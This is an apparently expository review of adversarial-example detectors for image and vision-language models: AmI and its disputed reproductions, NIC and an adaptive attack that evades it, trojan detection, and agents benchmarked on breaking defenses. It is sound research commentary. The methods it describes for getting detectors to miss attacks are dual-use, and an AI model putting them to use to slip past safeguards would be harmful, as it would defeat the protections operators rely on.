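Whatever the cause, Ma and Ye could not reproduce the published figures at the published settings, even with the original code and data. This is a serious problem for AmI, and a different one from the problem Carlini found. He showed that an attacker can get around a high detection rate by trying again. In Ma and Ye's tests at β = 60, AmI missed most patch and glasses attacks on the first attempt.

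### Whether a β of 5 rescues AmI

To test AmI against Carlini's attack, Ma and Ye generated 6,705 images with his code. They found that the code set β to 60 and suspected that this explained his result, so they compared that value with a β of 5. They sorted the outcomes by what each network answered:

| Original network | Attribute-steered model | AmI's result | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
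| Right person | Same person | Correctly passed | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right person | Someone else | False positive | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong person | Right person | Detected | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong person | Same wrong person | Missed | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong person | Another wrong person | Detected | 6 | 1,320 |
| Total | | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

At β = 60, three images fooled both networks. Ma and Ye ran these images again at β = 5, and AmI flagged all three. They described this as a 100% detection rate under Carlini's experimental conditions.

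The false positives undermine that claim. At β = 5, the original network correctly identified 5,385 images, and AmI flagged 4,948 of them, or 92%. A detector that flagged 92% of images at random would catch all three evading images 78% of the time.

The 92% comes from images produced by attacks that had failed to fool the original network, not from untouched photographs. Ma and Ye's definitions count these images as ordinary, so flagging one is a false positive, though one could argue that a detector should flag failed attacks too. The steered model also identified the right person in only 437 of all 6,705 images, or 6.5%. With β that low, the model rarely recognizes anyone, so its output differs from the original network's on almost every image.

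At β = 5, the steered model corrected none of the original network's 1,320 mistakes. This also conflicts with the idea behind AmI. If strengthening the neurons for eyes, nose and mouth brought out a person's real identity, the steered model should often have corrected those mistakes.

Ma and Ye did not repeat Carlini's search at the new setting, either. They retested images that had got past β = 60, whereas an attacker facing β = 5 would look for images that get past β = 5. The 1,320 detections suggest that this search would take longer. With no misses in that many independent trials, the true miss rate is probably below about 0.23%, which would raise the median number of attempts from 25 to 300 or more. That would slow down an attacker who ignores AmI, but the operator would have to reject nearly every photograph.

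The two columns are also hard to compare. β has no effect on the original network, yet that network misidentified only 13 of 4,264 images in the first column (β = 60) and 1,320 of 6,705 in the second. Ma and Ye say that they started 6,705 attacks at β = 60 and that 4,264 were "carried out successfully", but they don't explain what happened to the other 2,441. If both runs used the same images and the original network answered consistently, it misidentified 1,307 of those 2,441. More than half of the omitted images would then have been adversarial, compared with 0.3% of those counted, and the β = 60 column would show very little about how AmI handles adversarial examples at its published setting.

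The attack code and AmI may have used different copies of VGG-Face, which may partly explain why so many images failed at β = 60, since an image computed on one copy can fail to fool another. This would not explain why the count changed with β. Ma and Ye do not say how many original photographs they started from, and the individual cases they list involve only six people, so the thousands of images may be repeated attempts on very few faces.

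Ma and Ye wrongly criticized the AmI paper for testing only on adversarial examples and so overlooking false positives. Tao and colleagues measured false positives on two collections of ordinary photographs. The misunderstanding may come from the released code's instructions, which describe folders for the seven attacks but no set of ordinary test photographs.

### Different software, different answers

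Ma and Ye found that AmI's results also changed with the software used to run it. They used the Caffe framework on Linux and PyTorch on Windows and Mac. AmI caught none of four adversarial examples on Linux and two of four on Mac. On Windows they counted two of three, although the identity numbers they list for the third correspond to different people for the two networks, a mismatch AmI should flag.

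These samples are far too small to rank the systems. Ma and Ye also used a different framework on Linux than on Windows and Mac, so differences between Linux and the other two could come from either the framework or the operating system. They suggested that the Caffe and PyTorch versions of VGG-Face differ in accuracy, which would explain differences between frameworks but not those between Windows and Mac, since they used PyTorch on both.

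Even so, the individual cases show that results can differ between systems before AmI changes anything. The original network correctly identified the image of person 202 on Windows but classified the image of the same person as person 18 on Mac and Linux. If these were copies of one image, the same file was an adversarial example on Mac and Linux but not on Windows. Anyone comparing detection rates across systems would first have to check that the original network gives the same results on each.

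A search turned up no public reply from Tao and colleagues to Carlini's note or to either reproduction.

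## Later detectors from Purdue and elsewhere, and how they were tested

In February 2019, the month of Carlini's note, the four researchers behind AmI and their Purdue colleague Wen-Chuan Lee presented another detector at NDSS, a security conference. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, mention AmI only to say that it needs attributes defined by humans. Their new detector doesn't. (The lead author is Shiqing Ma, not the Qian Ma who later reran AmI.)

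### NIC and its two kinds of invariant

NIC stands for neural-network invariant checking, and the idea comes from software. Programmers often add checks that stop a program if a variable takes an impossible value or control jumps to the wrong place. NIC makes similar checks inside a network. It learns what is normal from ordinary inputs, so it needs no adversarial examples for training.

A value invariant describes the activations that ordinary inputs produce in one layer. NIC models these activations with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around examples of a single kind. NIC treats activations outside the boundary as suspicious.

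A provenance invariant describes how the activity in one layer leads to activity in the next. Modeling this directly was impractical, since a single layer in one of the networks had 802,816 neurons. Ma and colleagues instead attached a small classifier to each layer l:

D_l = softmax ∘ f_l ∘ … ∘ f₁

Here f₁ to f_l are the network's own layers, which stay frozen, and only the connections to the new softmax layer need training. D_l shows which class the network appears to favor at layer l. A one-class model learns which pairs of outputs from D_l and D_l₊₁ are typical for ordinary inputs. Between two neighboring layers, the prediction might change from "bat" to "bird", but it should rarely change from "dog" to "bird". A final model combines the evidence from all the layers.

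Ma and colleagues illustrated this with a trojaned copy of VGG-Face from the group's earlier work. When they stamped the trigger on a photograph of the actor Mark Pellegrino, the classifier at layer 17 still predicted Pellegrino, but the one at layer 18 predicted A.J. Buckley. NIC flagged every stamped face, with a false positive rate of 2.4%. Feature squeezing flagged 67%. Value invariants alone caught only 46% of the stamped faces, while provenance invariants alone caught all of them. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, however, value invariants caught 100% and provenance invariants 52%.

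In total, Ma and colleagues tried 11 attacks and 13 networks, with 100 adversarial examples for each attack on each network. Nearly all detection rates were above 90%. False positive rates were at most 4.2% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but between 7% and 16% on ImageNet.

### NIC against an attacker who knows it

Ma and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which Tao and colleagues had not done for AmI. The attacker knew everything about the network and the detector. The attack extended Carlini and Wagner's L2 method to search for an image that the network misclassifies but that produces activations and added-classifier outputs close to those for the original image.

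To make attacks harder, NIC used three detectors and took a majority vote. Each was trained on activations that had been randomly scaled and rounded. Rounding gives an attacker no useful gradient, so the attack began with a random search for an image that NIC did not flag.

The outcome depended on the constant that balances the size of the change against the attack's other goals. When Ma and colleagues kept it between 0.001 and 1,000,000, every attack failed. When they removed the limit, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST the average L2 change was 3.98, 1.4 times the 2.80 that Xu and colleagues had reported for an adaptive attack on feature squeezing. Making one image took about 1,200 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with about one second without a detector.

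I think the failures are weak evidence of security, because the attacker sets the constant and has no reason to limit it. Twenty minutes of computing is not much of a deterrent either. However, the 97% figure overstates the attack's success, since Ma and colleagues say the resulting images were usually unrecognizable to humans.

The attack may also have been harder than necessary. It was designed to keep activations close to those of the original image while forcing a different answer, and these goals conflict. An attacker only needs activations that look normal for some ordinary image of the wrong class. Relying on missing gradients was also risky. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers got around seven of nine defenses accepted at a 2018 conference, and all seven had depended on obscuring their gradients. A better attack on NIC might therefore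 have needed much smaller changes.

An independent comparison came two years later. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, tested eight detectors, including NIC and feature squeezing but not AmI. Against attacks computed with full access to the classifier, NIC had the highest average detection rate on all four image collections:

| Images | NIC's average detection rate | False positive rate |
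|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 10.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 85.7% | 10.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100% | 10.1% |

The CIFAR-10 result is well below what Ma and colleagues had reported, and the false positive rate is more than twice as high. NIC caught only 44% at the weakest FGSM setting. Part of the gap may come from the settings, because Aldahdooh and colleagues found NIC too slow to tune fully. NIC averaged 58% on CIFAR-10 against attacks that did not use the classifier's internals, while Aldahdooh and colleagues' own detector averaged 93%.

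None of the attackers in the comparison knew that a detector was present, so the results don't show how NIC would fare against a good adaptive attack. The tests of attacks computed on a substitute network also left out NIC, again because it requires too much computation.

### Related work on hidden behavior

The Purdue group also used its methods to look for trojans. ABS, presented at the CCS security conference in 2019, raises the activation of one inner neuron at a time and checks whether the network favors a particular class regardless of the input. If it does, ABS tries to reconstruct a trigger that would have the same effect. ParaFuzz, presented at NeurIPS in 2023, is closer to AmI's idea of checking a prediction against what a human perceives. It has a language model paraphrase a text, which should preserve the meaning but remove any trigger, and flags the text if the classifier's output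 changes.

Tao, a co-author of both, is now an assistant professor at the University of Utah. In his Future of Life Institute profile, *Guanhong Tao*, he explains his interest in AI safety by comparing AI with conventional software. He reasons that AI is becoming part of critical systems, so developers need to verify that nobody can manipulate it. He wants "software and systems perspectives" to guide its design and deployment.

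### Do ordinary predictions use only visible features?

AmI is based on the assumption that a network recognizes ordinary photographs mainly by features people can perceive. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave a reason to doubt this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that networks learn any pattern that helps them predict the label, including some that are invisible to people and easy for an attacker to reverse.

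For a task with two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature f as useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails the robustness condition. It helps classify ordinary images, but a small change to an image can make the feature indicate the wrong class.

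To test whether such features help, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabeled. For each training image, they picked a target class, added a small adversarial change that made an existing network classify it as that class, and relabeled it to match. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones.

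The new network did well, although nothing a person could see in its training images matched their labels. It must have learned something from the small changes that also helps to classify real cats. In a reply titled *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) gives the accuracy as 88% for the version with random target classes. But Goh found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of this, because the attack had also added faint traces of visible features.

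That objection has less force against another version of the experiment, in which the target is always the next class in the list. In that version, the visible content of each image is consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would misclassify ordinary images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and found that the new networks still learned to classify ordinary images.

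Wallace (2019) raised a different objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, which is that a network can learn to classify correctly from a completely mislabeled training set even if nobody has altered the images. Wallace treats the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from another network's errors. On this view, some of the new network's success may come from information about the first network contained in those errors. This complicates the interpretation of the experiment, but it doesn't support the assumption that networks use only what people see.

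If VGG-Face also uses features that people cannot see, some of the neurons AmI damps would be helping to identify people correctly, and damping them could cause false positives on ordinary photographs. An attacker could also use those features to make a photograph of one person produce activations similar to those from another person's photographs, which NIC might also classify as normal. Ilyas and colleagues concluded more broadly that explanations that are both meaningful to humans and faithful to the network depend on how the network was trained, and AmI does not change the training.

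But they did not test face networks, and their experiment does not show how much an ordinary prediction depends on invisible features. Not all adversarial examples exploit such features. Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an adversarial change also affected the copies' answers. If the change barely affected them, they called the example a "bug", meaning it exploited a quirk of one network. Many examples were bugs when the attacker could make only small changes, but most used features that the networks shared when the changes were larger.

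The difference matters for detectors that disturb the image or the network. Crawford and colleagues made small random crops, flips, rotations and color changes to examples they had designed not to transfer to other copies of the network, and about 86% returned to the correct class. Examples from an ordinary attack kept their false label about 95% of the time. AmI's hypothesis may therefore describe bugs fairly well, and its trimming and stretching of grids may catch them for the same reason. The few Carlini images that got past AmI may have been of the other kind, though Crawford's experiments used small photographs and house numbers, not faces.

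Generating an explanation of a network's answer doesn't avoid the problem either. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2020) showed that an attacker can fool a classifier and manipulate the explanation of its answer at the same time.

### Stricter tests, and agents that run them

By 2020, designers commonly tested their own defenses with adaptive attacks, but often not well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen recent defenses from leading machine-learning conferences whose designers had tried such attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each needs careful tuning to the defense.

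This made convincing tests laborious, since an expert had to study every new defense. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measured whether AI agents could do that work. Each agent is given an image classifier's defense and must write an attack that breaks it. Some of the defenses resemble homework exercises, with code written to be easy to follow, and others are researchers' original code.

The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercise-like defenses but only 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%, although their scores on the exercises were almost the same (79% and 75%). These figures are from 2025 and the models are now several generations old, so today's agents can probably do better.

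An agent that studies each defense and writes a new attack for it is still doing the tuning that Tramèr and colleagues described, but a human expert no longer has to do all of it. A designer can now run such an agent before publishing a defense, though Carlini's warning about failed attacks applies to agents too.

### Sparse features in a vision-language model

The closest recent relative of AmI is SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (May 2026) describes it. Like AmI, SAEgis selects a small set of internal features and leaves the original model's weights unchanged. But AmI selects neurons tied to parts of a face, while SAEgis selects features tied to attacks, whether or not people can interpret them.

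The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct the model's activations from many features while using only a few at a time. This one has 32,768 features, of which 64 can be active at once. The designers trained it on 500,000 samples, then compared feature activity on 800 ordinary and 100 adversarial images. They kept the 256 features whose activity rose most on the adversarial images.

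To check a new image, SAEgis counts how many of those 256 features are active, averaged over the small pieces into which the model divides the image:

N(x) = (1/|T|) · Σₜ (number of selected features active at piece t)

T is the set of pieces. SAEgis flags the image if N(x) exceeds a threshold. The designers set this threshold so that SAEgis would flag 2% of a separate set of ordinary images. The best version averages the counts from three places in the model.

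This version detected 97.0% of adversarial images on average when the images used to choose features came from the same collection as the test images, and 96.2% when they came from a different one. False positives rose when the collections differed, and were highest when the designers chose features using medical images and tested the detector on everyday photographs. In that test, it caught all 100 adversarial images with a precision of 81.9%. The test set also contained 100 ordinary images, so the detector wrongly flagged about 22% of them instead of the intended 2%.

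Using several layers also improved detection of attacks that had not been used to choose the features. A single late layer caught only 28% to 58% of these examples, while the three-layer version caught 90% to 99%. A simpler method that compared the model's raw activations did just as well on new attacks and on familiar image collections. Sparse features did better when the type of image changed; their precision averaged 93.1%, compared with 71.4% for raw activations.

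The paper reports no attack designed to evade SAEgis, so the detection rates it gives, like AmI's 94%, apply only to attacks that don't take the detector into account. An attacker who did could try to fool the model while keeping the activations of the 256 selected features low.

### A verifier trained on adaptive attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, published in November, made adaptive attacks part of the training. They keep the original classifier fixed and train a copy of it, the verifier, to recognize the correct class even in adversarial images. The detector flags an image when the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's answer:

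A(x) = 1 − (verifier's probability for the class chosen by the classifier)

Each class has its own threshold, set so that the detector should flag about 5% of ordinary images.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also use "activation signatures", which somewhat resemble AmI's witnesses. For each class, they select up to 256 activations that distinguish genuine members from adversarial examples aimed at that class. Training uses attacks designed to fool the classifier, mislead the verifier and imitate the target class's signature, but the finished detector doesn't use the signatures.

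They then attacked the detector with full knowledge of it. The L∞ results below come from projected gradient descent, a version of BIM that starts from a random point. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255.

| Result | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5.6% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Detection rate, L∞ attack | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Share that evaded detection, L∞ attack | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
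| Detection rate, L2 attack | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |
| Share that evaded detection, L2 attack | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The detection and evasion figures don't add up to exactly 100% because the detection rates are calculated at a false positive rate of exactly 5%, while the evasion figures are based on the detector's actual thresholds. Two other L∞ attacks not used to train the verifier gave almost the same results. The L2 attack, which was also not used in training, evaded detection almost every time on two of the three collections.

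These detection rates are lower than AmI's or NIC's, but they come from a much harder test. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed the L∞ attack at four simpler detectors, including one that classified images by the internal activations they produced, 97% to 100% of the adversarial examples evaded detection. The improvement came from training on adaptive attacks. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, omitting this training raised the share of adversarial examples that evaded the verifier from 53.8% to 99.8%.

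The signatures did not improve detection. On CIFAR-10, a verifier trained without them let through 51.1% of L∞ adversarial examples, compared with 57.2% for the full version. The signatures helped the verifier classify ordinary images more accurately.
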